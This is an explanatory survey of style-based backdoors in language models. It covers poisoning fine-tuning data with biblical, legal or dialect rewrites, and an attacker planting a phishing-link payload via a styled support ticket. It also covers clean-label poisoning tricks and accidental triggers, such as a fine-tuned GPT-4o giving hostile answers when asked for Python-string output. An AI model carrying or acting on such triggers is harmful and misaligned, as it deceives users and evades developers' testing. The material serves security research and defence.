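# Writing Style and Formatting as Hidden Triggers for Unsafe Language Model Behaviour

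## What a style trigger is

A style trigger is a way of writing that switches a large language model from its normal behaviour to quite different, unwanted behaviour. The style might be biblical prose, a dialect, an angry tone or the layout of a code template. If the writer keeps the meaning but drops the style, the model behaves normally again. The style of a request usually affects the answer in harmless ways; a formal question, for example, tends to get a formal reply. Researchers have built style triggers on purpose to study them as a security threat, and have also found models that acquired something similar by accident during training.

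### A model that agrees on cue

Developers train a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the web, as its weights, which are billions of numbers, are adjusted. In fine-tuning, which comes next, the developer or anyone else with a copy of the model trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good answers, until it does a particular job well.

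Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains only a correction BA, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. B and A are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, can be as small as one or two. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, a full correction takes about 151 million numbers, while B and A with r = 4 take about 98,000 in total. The method cut the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, which is small enough for strangers to share easily, though a user still needs the original model to run it.

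Fine-tuning teaches a model whatever patterns the training examples contain, including any that a saboteur put there. Altering or adding examples for this purpose is called data poisoning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless case in which a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often include the user's guess, such as that the capital of Peru is Quito, and the unaltered examples teach the model to answer "Lima" regardless. Khilar put a short, meaningless phrase in front of some examples and changed their answers to endorse the user's guess, right or wrong. After training on the mixture, the model answers "Lima" unless the user types the phrase, in which case it agrees that the capital is Quito.

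The conditional behaviour is a backdoor. The phrase is its trigger, and the agreement it switches on is the payload. A real attacker would choose a more harmful payload, such as a phishing link in a summary or compliance with a dangerous request, but the mechanism would be the same.

Ordinary testing does not expose a backdoor like this, because the model is trained to answer normally on ordinary text and to produce the payload on triggered text. Khilar's models still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as they would have without the poison. A tester who suspects a backdoor has to guess the phrase. Khilar's example is four tokens long, where a token is a word fragment that the model reads. The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are nearly six billion billion possible four-token phrases.

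### From a phrase to a style

Suppose the saboteur now drops the phrase and rewrites the chosen questions in the style of the King James Bible. The user who thinks the capital is Quito now writes, "Tell me, I pray thee, which city is chief over the land of Peru, for I deem it to be Quito." The saboteur keeps the changed answers. A model trained on enough of these examples can learn to agree with any user who writes in that style.

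In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the first backdoors of this kind, in programs that sort text into categories. They defined style as patterns of word choice and sentence construction that do not depend on a text's meaning. They produced their examples with style transfer, which automatically rewrites a text in another style while keeping its meaning. This took specialised software in 2021, but a general-purpose language model now does it on request.

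When the trigger is a style, it does not depend on any single word. The question about Peru would still sound like scripture without "thee". Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, compare different triggers using one harmless question about databases. A stray two-letter word or an irrelevant remark about a film is immediately noticeable, whereas biblical, legal and step-by-step rewordings read as fluent English. A defender who searches for an out-of-place word therefore has nothing to find, and checking the content of the request does not help either, because the rewording leaves it unchanged.

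A human reader, too, sees more or less ordinary text, although a clerk would surely notice a complaint written in Shakespearean English. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend styles without conspicuous features or rare usages, and people write in three of their six styles (informal, legal and step-by-step) every day. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses the emotional tone of a message as the trigger, rather than a fixed phrase.

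The experiments vary quite different things under the loose term "style", including dialect. One dialect they use is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

| Kind of style | What varies | Plain version | Restyled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | The grammar and vocabulary of a community or region | The library is usually open on Sundays. | The library be open Sundays. (AAE, where this "be" marks a habit) |
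| Register | The language that suits a situation, such as legal, informal or scriptural | When does the library open? | Kindly advise at what hour the library admits the public. |
| Tone | The attitude or emotion that the wording conveys | When does the library open? | For heaven's sake, when does the library open? |
| Typography | The characters and how they look | When does the library open? | WHEN DOES THE LIBRARY OPEN? |
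| Formatting | The arrangement of the text | When does the library open? | Topic: library. Needed: opening time. |

Real messages mix these features freely. For example, an angry complaint in capitals changes both tone and typography. Tone is also the hardest to separate from content, since anger is arguably part of what an angry message means.

### Three rates, and an invented test

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which an attack produces the intended behaviour. For a backdoor, those inputs contain the trigger. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload still appears. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added, so nobody can work it out by testing the finished model.

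Take an invented case. A developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 questions with answers, and an attacker has restyled 50 of them as scripture and changed their answers. The poisoning rate is 50/1,000, or 5%. A tester then puts 200 biblical questions and 200 ordinary ones to the model, each with a wrong guess in it. The model endorses the guess in 184 of the biblical questions and 6 of the ordinary ones:

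- attack success rate: 184/200 = 92%
- false activation rate: 6/200 = 3%

A rate of three per cent on ordinary questions would probably ruin the attack. If the model answers 10,000 such questions a day and ten of them happen to be in biblical prose, the trigger produces about nine wrong agreements and the ordinary questions produce about 300, which somebody would notice. Style triggers are more prone to this problem than fixed phrases because plenty of people write legal English, while nobody types a nonsense phrase by chance. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues put the backdoor into GPT-3.5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's text, without changing any weights. The payload appeared on 26.5% of ordinary customer-support tickets when the trigger was legal style, and on none when it was a fixed sentence.

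Wei and colleagues call this figure the false positive rate, but that term also describes the mistakes of safety filters, such as flagging an innocent sentence in dialect. *BadMoE* (2025) uses the less ambiguous term "false-activation rate" and measured it on 2,464 inputs without a trigger. A tester who sees no false activations in 200 prompts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5%. The same result on 2,464 prompts would rule out rates above roughly 0.1%.

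The poisoning rate can mislead too, because a tiny share of a huge training set may still be enough to install a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents in the pre-training data installed a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share. But the trigger was a fixed string and the payload was gibberish, so the result does not establish that 250 documents could teach a model to react to a style. Wei and colleagues, who did train style triggers into models, poisoned 20% of a small fine-tuning set.

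### Planted, accidental, or neither

A model can behave worse in one style than in another even if nobody planted a trigger in it. The evidence falls into three cases, the first of which is planted triggers like those above.

Ordinary fine-tuning can create a trigger by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful conversation and insecure computer code, with the code making up 20%. On standard test questions unrelated to programming, the model gave harmful or hostile answers less than 0.4% of the time. When it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure examples, the rate rose to 22.3%. The experimenters chose the insecure code deliberately but did not design a trigger. The format became one because similar formatting appeared in the insecure examples.

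Commercial models show milder versions. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model had the sum right, but something in the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting people. Murray and colleagues attribute such failures to batches of training data in which a certain phrasing happened to appear with a certain kind of answer. They could trace the connection to particular data only in Tülu 3, whose developers have published its full training set.

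In the remaining case, models react to style although nobody has tampered with them or identified a cause in their training data. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets and reduced each to its subject by removing wording such as "create a list of". They gave both versions to 36 models, and 32 complied more often with the fuller version. Most of the removed wording only asked for the answer in some format, which is a narrower feature of style than dialect or tone.

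The distinction between plain sensitivity and an accidental trigger depends partly on the available evidence. Xiao and colleagues found that for the OLMo models, whose training data are open, the wording that raised compliance was also more common in the fine-tuning data. Some of what now looks like plain sensitivity may be an accidental trigger that nobody has traced yet.

Confusing the cases can make an attack look much stronger than it is. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran the restyled test sentences from earlier style attacks through text classifiers that had not been poisoned. These classifiers gave the attacker's answer on about 79% to 91% of the sentences, compared with about 8% to 9% when the trigger was a fixed word. This was partly because the rewriting sometimes changed a sentence's meaning, which made the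 attacker's answer correct. Some restyled sentences were also so unlike the training data that mistakes were to be expected.

Shen and colleagues proposed subtracting the clean model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's. For one film-review classifier with poetry as the trigger, the attack success rate was 93%, of which the backdoor contributed 14 percentage points. In the invented test, if an untouched copy of the model endorses the wrong guess in 150 of the 200 biblical questions, perhaps because it plays along with the archaic voice, then the poisoning accounts for 17 of the 92 points.

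The cases also call for different repairs. If a downloaded adapter misbehaves on prompts in legal English, a user who doesn't try the same prompts on the original model may accuse the uploader of sabotage when the original model already had the fault. Deleting the adapter would not fix it. An accidental trigger calls for work on the training data, and searching for an intruder would waste time.

### How poison reaches users

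Web text is the most open route for planting a trigger in a model, because developers collect pre-training data from a huge range of sites. Some datasets are lists of web addresses with no stored text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace their content. Publishers of these datasets can supply a digital fingerprint of the original content so that downloaders can detect the change, but this doesn't help if the page was malicious from the start.

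Fewer people handle fine-tuning data, but they are often strangers to the developer. Developers gather example answers from outside contractors and large numbers of volunteers. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of web poisoning. An attacker could also poison preference data. Many developers have people compare pairs of answers and then train the model towards the ones they prefer, so a dishonest rater could favour bad answers whenever a trigger is present. NIST cites work in which poisoning at this stage made a model comply with harmful requests in general when the prompt contained a particular word.

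An attacker can also supply a finished model instead of tampering with the data. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, name outsourced training and third-party platforms as standard ways to save money that also give attackers access. Adapters make this easy. Public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), and users often merge one into their model after little more than a quick check. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapter weights as hard to inspect directly for hidden behaviour, so an ordinary user gains little from looking inside the file. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) therefore argues that the adapter itself often needs vetting. NIST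 notes that some backdoors survive both a user's own fine-tuning and additional safety training.

An attacker also has to get the trigger into the model's input, which is easier to do unnoticed with a style than with a nonsense phrase. Wei and colleagues imagine a company that uses a downloaded model to summarise emails and draft replies to support tickets. The attacker, who supplied the model, sends in a ticket with a few sentences in the trigger style. The model processes it like any other ticket and puts the attacker's link into the draft, which an employee may forward to a customer. Nobody inside the company has typed anything unusual, and the ticket contains no suspicious link or command.

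## How firmly style is encoded in text

The attacker's support ticket works only if a few sentences carry enough style for a model to recognise. The longest record of evidence on this comes from stylometry, the measurement of writing style, which scholars used to settle who wrote disputed texts before they had computers. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) describes its two main tasks. In authorship attribution, the researcher picks a text's author from a small pool of candidates. In authorship verification, the researcher decides whether a single candidate wrote the text. Recognising a trigger is somewhat different, since many people can write legal English or imitate the Bible, but the same research shows which features carry style and how much rewriting they survive.

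### Function words and the Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays in favour of the new US Constitution, all under the name Publius. Historians long disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the question in *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964). Hamilton and Madison wrote very much alike. According to Time, sentences in their known essays average 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

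Mosteller and Wallace counted function words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, because a writer's rate for "of" stays fairly steady, while the rate for "war" or "legislature" depends on the subject of the essay. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison. Another difference, found by Douglass Adair, is that Hamilton wrote "while" and Madison wrote "whilst".

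A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton should contain "upon" about six times, so its absence would be evidence that he didn't write it. But about three in four 100-word passages by Hamilton would not contain the word, so attributing a short passage requires combining evidence from many words. Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' theorem to turn the rates of 30 words into combined odds for one author or the other, and concluded that Madison wrote all twelve essays. Most later studies agree, though Rudman (2012) argues that many of the twelve, and perhaps all, were joint work, which a test designed to choose between two authors is poorly suited to detect.

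### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows published a simpler measure, Delta, which works with any number of candidate authors and needs no hand-picked words. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* describes how Burrows demonstrated it on verse by 25 English Restoration poets, using the 150 most frequent words in the whole collection.

The first step is to standardise each word's frequency. If fᵢ(X) is the rate of word i in text X, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that rate across the collection, then

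zᵢ(X) = (fᵢ(X) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Delta is the mean absolute difference between these standardised frequencies in the disputed text T and in the known work of a candidate A, over n words:

Δ(T, A) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(T) − zᵢ(A)|

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the most likely author. The invented example below uses three words and two candidates, with rates per 1,000 words and z-scores in brackets.

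| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 70 (1.0) | 65 (0.5) | 72 (1.2) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 25 (−1.0) | 28 (−0.4) | 36 (1.2) |
| to | 25 | 4 | 27 (0.5) | 29 (1.0) | 21 (−1.0) |

- Author A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.53
- Author B: (0.2 + 2.2 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.30

A is the closer match by Delta, even though B is closer on "the". If we didn't divide by σ, the most common words would dominate the result because their rates vary by larger amounts.

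The example also shows why style is hard to remove by hand. Suppose a forger adds enough "and"s to match B's rate of 36. B's Delta falls to 0.57 and A's rises to 0.87, so changing the frequency of one word reverses the attribution. But with Burrows's 150 words, the same edit would move either score by at most 0.015, so the forger would have to adjust the frequencies of dozens of words that most writers never think about.

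### Style embeddings, and how topic leaks in

Delta ignores punctuation, spelling and word order. A neural network can learn useful features itself if it has enough text labelled by author. In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) trained a network that turns a collection of texts into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that act as coordinates. The network is trained to place texts by the same author close together.

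The training method is contrastive. Each batch contains 256 collections, two by each of 128 authors. For a collection i and its partner j by the same author, training adjusts the network to increase

log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ]

Here z is a collection's embedding (not the z-score above), zᵢ·zⱼ is the similarity of two embeddings, and k runs over every other collection in the batch. The value rises when the partners move closer together and when the other collections move away, and computing it doesn't require a definition of style. The constant τ is 0.01, so small that a lead of 0.05 in similarity multiplies a pair's weight by about 148.

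A network trained on comments by a million Reddit users ranked the right author among its top eight candidates 66% of the time on new Reddit data. A network trained on Amazon reviews did so 83% of the time on other Amazon reviews but only 24% of the time on Reddit. Rivera Soto and colleagues concluded that such embeddings are not universal, and attributed Reddit's advantage as training data partly to its size and partly to its wider range of subjects. If a reviewer writes only about fishing tackle, a network can match their reviews by subject and learn little about their style.

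Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much networks trained to recognise writing style rely on topic instead. They trained networks on 210,000 sets of three Reddit posts, two by one author and a third by someone else, and varied only where the third post came from. A network trained with random third posts picked out the matching author 77% of the time when tested on random third posts, but 59% of the time when the third post came from the same conversation as the first, so that topic gave little help. Guessing gives 50%, so two thirds of the network's lead over chance had come from something other than style, most likely topic. Networks trained with third posts from the same conversation scored 70% on the random test and 68% on the same-conversation test.

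They also tested style against content. Given an informal sentence, a network had to choose between a formal paraphrase of it and an informal sentence about something else. The second was the correct match for style. RoBERTa, an ordinary pre-trained language model, chose it 5% of the time, and the best of the retrained networks chose it 42% of the time, which is below chance. When content could not help, plain RoBERTa matched sentences by style 80% of the time, with 83% on formality and 100% on the use of contractions. An ordinary language model therefore encodes a good deal about style, but content outweighs it unless further training gives style more weight.

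The features the best network learned were often tiny. When Wegmann and colleagues sorted posts into seven clusters by embedding, one cluster consisted almost entirely of posts without a final punctuation mark, and another contained most of the posts with a lower-case "i" for "I". In a third, 90% of posts used a curly apostrophe, compared with an average of 0% in the other clusters. The choice of apostrophe often depends on the writer's keyboard or software, so a style embedding can reflect the device a person used.

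In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) removed content from the training text by blanking out all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, nearly half of all tokens. The networks usually became only slightly worse at finding an author's other writing, and in some cases improved. The remaining grammar and punctuation must therefore carry most of the information needed to match an author's writing, although Wang and colleagues doubt that content can be removed completely.

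Identifying an author by style may not require specialised training. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) uses the probabilities that a general-purpose language model assigns to text. With large enough models, the method matched or beat contrastively trained networks in most of the paper's experiments. This setup is closer to that of an attacker, who normally starts from a general-purpose model.

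### How much text it takes

Attribution quickly becomes less reliable as texts get shorter. One sentence rarely shows how a person writes numbers or abbreviates words, so Rivera Soto and colleagues gave their network up to 16 comments at a time. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) used reviews with a median length of only 50 to 60 characters, many of them full of stock phrases. These reviews contained too few clues to separate authors well, so the study proposes combining several posts.

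Recent models are better at identifying authors from single texts, but mainly when the writer is already familiar to them. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of about 30% of Reddit comments, and accuracy rose with comment length. It was right in all five runs on 92.7% of comments by the 39 users most familiar to it, but on only 0.4% of comments by completely unfamiliar users. A comment's subject can also reveal its author, so these numbers don't measure style alone.

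Detecting a style trigger is easier than identifying one author among thousands. The model only has to separate, say, scripture from ordinary English, and one or two words may be enough for that. RoBERTa's scores on formality and contractions came from single sentences. Attribution results on short texts therefore probably understate how well a model can detect a conspicuous style, though they do suggest that subtle styles are hard to detect.

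### Disguise and imitation

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, studied what happens when writers try to hide their style. They recruited 45 people online, each of whom supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing. Each then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while disguising their style, and another passage about their day in imitation of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The whole task took about an hour and required little skill. Many participants said they had "dumbed down" their prose.

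When writers disguised their style, the accuracy of the three attribution methods fell to roughly the level of guessing. Only the most detailed method, which counted 557 features, stayed above that level. The methods attributed imitations of McCarthy to McCarthy himself up to 67% of the time, although the most detailed method did so only about half as often as the others.

These results may overstate how easily style can be erased, because the experiment lacked a control group. Brennan and colleagues compared the disguised essays with samples of earlier writing, in which one person's passages often covered similar subjects, so some of the fall in accuracy may have come from the change of subject. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) repeated the test with new participants, some of whom described their neighbourhood without disguising their style. With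 ten candidates, attribution was correct for about 40% of undisguised essays and 20% of disguised ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Disguise still halved accuracy, but from a much lower starting point than the original study implied. Each group had only 17 to 27 writers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A forger who knows which features a method counts can fool it more easily. Brennan and colleagues cite earlier work on the Federalist Papers in which 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift an essay's attribution from Madison to Hamilton. That work altered the measured frequencies without rewriting the essays, so the changes didn't have to read naturally.

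### Paraphrase and translation by machine

Translation software can disguise an author's style by changing every sentence, and newer software removes more of the style. In 2012, Brennan and colleagues translated passages into German or Japanese and back into English. Accuracy at identifying the authors generally fell from about 65% to 50% for two of their methods and from about 85% to 75% for the third, but the translations were poor and often changed the meaning. By the time of the 2022 replication, Google had moved to neural translation, and a round trip through Japanese hid authors about as well as imitating another writer did. Translation could still preserve a writer's habits, such as a misspelling of "optimistic" that survived a round trip through German.

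Wang and colleagues used a program to paraphrase text sentence by sentence, then tested how well a network could still identify the author. The score is the average of one divided by the right author's rank, so a network that always ranked the right author first would score 1. On Reddit the score fell from 0.263 to 0.026, as if the right author had dropped from about fourth place to about thirty-eighth. The score for an embedding designed to capture meaning fell much less, from 0.043 to 0.026, which suggests that the paraphrases had mainly removed style. On fan fiction the first network's score fell only from 0.325 to 0.139, possibly because stories are full of names, which paraphrases tend to keep.

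Other paraphrasers remove less of an author's style. In *I Am No One* (2026), plain paraphrasing by a language model lowered an attribution score from 66 to 53 out of 100. When the model first built a profile of the author's habits from five samples and used it to guide the rewriting, the score fell to 26. The two studies used different authors and tests, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that paraphrasing removes style reliably only when the software targets style or happens to change the features that matter. Defenders who rewrite prompts to break a style trigger therefore can't be sure that the rewrite removes the style that sets it off.

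Rewriting also replaces the old style with a new one. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three language models revise personal narratives. The originals varied widely, but the revisions from all three models moved towards a similar style. Even for the model that preserved the most, a comparison of stylistic features matched fewer than 15% of revisions to their originals. That comparison used only a few features, such as word length and the variety of letter sequences, so a stronger one might have matched more. The models' own styles are easier to identify. Sun and colleagues (2025), cited in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026), told five chat models apart with 97.1% accuracy and found that the signal survived paraphrase, translation and summarisation.

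Imitating a particular author is harder than concealing who wrote a text. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites an experiment in which carefully planned attacks with open models defeated authorship verification up to 92% of the time when concealing the author and up to 78% when imitating someone else. Simply asking a model to write like a given person works much less well. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that such prompting does not get past verification.

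### Individual style, register and dialect

An individual's style consists mostly of small differences in how often features occur, which show up over many sentences, but it can be persistent. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) compared analysts' reports on American law while holding topic, register, format and length constant, and could still tell the analysts apart. It could also do so when it mixed document formats.

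Register is a stronger signal than individual style in a short text. A reader can recognise the vocabulary and sentence patterns of a legal notice or a psalm in one line, and the same person can switch in and out of these registers. Register also affects the function words that stylometrists rely on. Dialogue is full of "I" and "you", while description uses more of "the" and "of". Wang and colleagues trained versions of one network on about 100,000, one million and five million authors. Versions trained on more authors were better at identifying individuals but worse at recognising broad styles such as poetry, song lyrics and the Bible. The researchers' explanation is that training on more authors makes the network rely more on features that distinguish one person from another.

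Dialect falls somewhere in between. A community shares it, as with a register, but speakers don't necessarily adopt it for an occasion, and its grammatical markers appear only where the sentence calls for them. The habitual "be" of AAE, for example, appears only in sentences about habits. The number of markers may therefore vary with length, from none in an AAE speaker's short message to several in a longer one. Dialect can also overlap with subject, age or the website where people write. Wegmann and colleagues expected their embeddings to pick up habits shared by groups of authors as well as individual ones, so it is hard to say exactly what a network has learned from a dialect sample.

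Stylometry shows that ordinary text carries style in many small features that are difficult to remove all at once, but this does not mean that a model will learn any given style as a trigger. An authorship network is trained to tell apart up to millions of authors, whereas a poisoned fine-tuning set may contain only a few hundred restyled examples, and these can differ from the rest in subject or length as well as style. If the intended trigger is biblical style, for example, a model might learn to react only to "thee" and miss scripture that lacks it. If one program restyled all the examples, the model might instead learn that program's habits and ignore biblical prose written by a person. In either case, the attack success rate would be high on test prompts from the same program, so a convincing experiment needs triggered prompts from another source.

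## How text classifiers were taught to react to a style

Researchers first built style triggers into text classifiers, which assign each text a label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier labels a film review positive or negative, and a toxicity detector labels a comment abusive or acceptable. Someone who had planted a backdoor in a toxicity detector could get abuse past it by writing in the trigger style.

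The founding results date from 2021 and 2022. The attacks usually targeted BERT, a Google model with 110 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the software of the time was much worse at restyling text than a present-day language model. But researchers still use the attacks as test cases. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tests its defences against two of them, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) against one. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* also uses one of the original news datasets to attack much larger models.

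### The poisoned training objective

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels. The usual loss for an example is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to its label. A probability of 95% gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0.

Suppose an attacker restyles a share p of the training examples and gives them all the same label, y\*. The average loss over the whole training set is then a weighted sum:

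L = (1 − p) × [average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean examples] + p × [average of ℓ(f(s(x)), y\*) over the restyled examples]

Here f is the classifier, x is a text, y is its correct label, s(x) is the restyled text and ℓ is the loss on one example. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term falls when the classifier gives restyled text the attacker's label. Its weight, p, is the poisoning rate, so an attacker can set it by choosing how many examples to restyle, without changing the training program.

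An invented case shows why the classifier stays accurate on ordinary text. Let p be 20%, let the restyled texts all be negative reviews with the label "positive", and let half of the clean reviews be positive. The classifier gives 95% probability to whichever answer it chooses. It could behave in three ways:

- Judge every review by its content: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.64
- Call every review positive: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.0) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.23
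- Judge ordinary reviews by their content and call restyled ones positive: 0.05

Learning the backdoor gives by far the lowest loss. Most of the training data is still labelled correctly, so errors on ordinary reviews add a lot to the loss, and the classifier can avoid them if it can tell ordinary text from text in the trigger style. When many ordinary texts share that style, the two loss terms conflict, and either the attack or the normal accuracy suffers.

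### Sentence structure and biblical prose

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used sentence structure as the trigger. Their paraphrasing software, SCPN, rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical outline. The outline they chose begins with a subordinate clause, so "The plot collapses in the final act" might become "When the final act comes, the plot collapses." Only 0.01% of the film reviews in their training data had this structure.

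The researchers restyled 20% of the training examples. BERT then gave the attacker's label to more than 98% of restyled test texts on all three datasets, while its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. In a further test, they poisoned 30% of the data, then trained the model again on clean data only. The backdoor still worked on 91.5% of restyled film reviews and over 99% of restyled texts in the other two datasets.

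An LSTM, an older kind of network, learned the trigger less well, reaching 93% on film reviews. To test how much each trained model had learned about structure, Qi and colleagues attached a small classifier to its internal representations and used it to pick out the restyled sentences. This worked 78% of the time for the LSTM and 97% for BERT. The researchers suggest that more powerful models may be easier to backdoor because they are better at learning many kinds of features.

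*Mind the Style of Text!*, by an overlapping team, extended the attack from sentence structure to whole styles. It used STRAP, software that paraphrases a sentence into neutral wording and then rewrites it in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. To choose a trigger, Qi and colleagues trained the target model to distinguish original reviews from restyled ones and took the style it recognised best. BERT recognised biblical reviews 95% of the time, and the biblical style succeeded as a trigger on film reviews 95% of the time. For the tweet style, the figures were 78% and 72%. The paper gives a rule for setting the poisoning rate rather than a number, which is to maximise attack success while keeping the drop in clean accuracy on held-out data below three points.

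The table shows the results for BERT. The attacker's labels were "positive", "not offensive" or "clean", and "world news".

| Trigger | Task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening clause | Film reviews | 98.2% | 90.9% | 92.2% |
| Opening clause | Offensive language | 99.2% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| Opening clause | News topics | 99.9% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
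| Biblical prose | Film reviews | 94.7% | 88.6% | 91.7% |
| Biblical prose | Hate speech | 90.7% | 89.9% | 92.4% |
| Biblical prose | News topics | 97.6% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

For the biblical attack, Qi and colleagues added a second loss that trained the model to detect which examples were poisoned. This raised the success rate on film reviews from 92.2% to 94.7%, but it requires control over the training process, which someone who only contributes data doesn't have. *Textual Backdoor Attacks Can Be More Harmful via Two Simple Tricks* (2022) uses the same extra task and also keeps the original of every restyled example in the training set. The model is then trained on pairs of examples that have nearly the same content but different labels, and that differ mainly in style. The two changes strengthened attacks even at low poisoning rates.

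Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, tested a similar attack, LISM, on five model architectures and three security-related tasks, with three trigger styles. LISM paraphrases each sentence separately, so the poisoned texts share almost no words or phrases, and there are few words strongly linked to wrong answers for a defence to flag. Pan and colleagues report that the attack was effective and stealthy against three possible countermeasures. They describe it as the first hidden-trigger attack to use linguistic style, though *Mind the Style of Text!* came out the year before.

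Shen and colleagues found that most of the style attack's success came from texts that unpoisoned classifiers also got wrong. On hate speech, poisoning BERT with biblical prose raised the rate at which it gave the attacker's label only from 89.6% to 90.7%. Mistakes by unpoisoned classifiers explained much less of the sentence-structure attack's success, so that trigger was a real backdoor. Unpoisoned BERT gave the attacker's label to 25% of restructured film reviews and 4% of restructured offensive posts, compared with 98% and 99% after poisoning.

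Shen's figures for style may be too high, however. The figure for unpoisoned BERT on film reviews in a biblical style is 80%, but *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) reports only 66.5% for a classifier poisoned with the same style attack. The studies used different models and poisoning methods, so the numbers need not match, but one would not normally expect an unpoisoned classifier to score higher than a poisoned one.

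### Poison with correct labels

The attacks in the table flip labels. For example, a restyled hostile review is marked positive in the training data, and anyone who reads it can see that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a correct label. The attacker might rewrite only favourable reviews in biblical prose and leave them marked positive. If almost every training review in that style is favourable, the classifier may learn to treat the style as a sign of a positive review. The attacker can then get a hostile review classified as positive by writing it in biblical prose.

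Clean-label poisoning is harder because the classifier can fit correct labels without learning the style. In the invented case above, a classifier that ignored style had a loss of 3.0 on each restyled review. With correct labels, the loss is only 0.05, because the praise in the review already explains the label. You and Lowd therefore have the attacker train a separate clean classifier and use the restyled examples that this classifier is most likely to get wrong. The style is more useful on those examples because the content alone isn't enough to predict the label. Their earlier work with Hammoudeh, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), applied clean-label poisoning to toxicity detectors, with "nontoxic" as the attacker's label.

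The 2025 study by You and Lowd aimed for triggers that people would not notice. They had a language model rewrite text using one stylistic attribute at a time, such as old-fashioned diction or short, choppy sentences. Biblical English, by contrast, combines archaic words, unusual syntax and a formal tone, all of which stand out among film reviews. They poisoned 5% of the data, or about 350 film reviews, and accuracy on clean text stayed within two points of normal.

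Seven paid students, all native English speakers, also read samples. They first judged whether each text was positive or negative. Later they saw pages of 20 texts, half of them poisoned, and picked out the ones that seemed odd.

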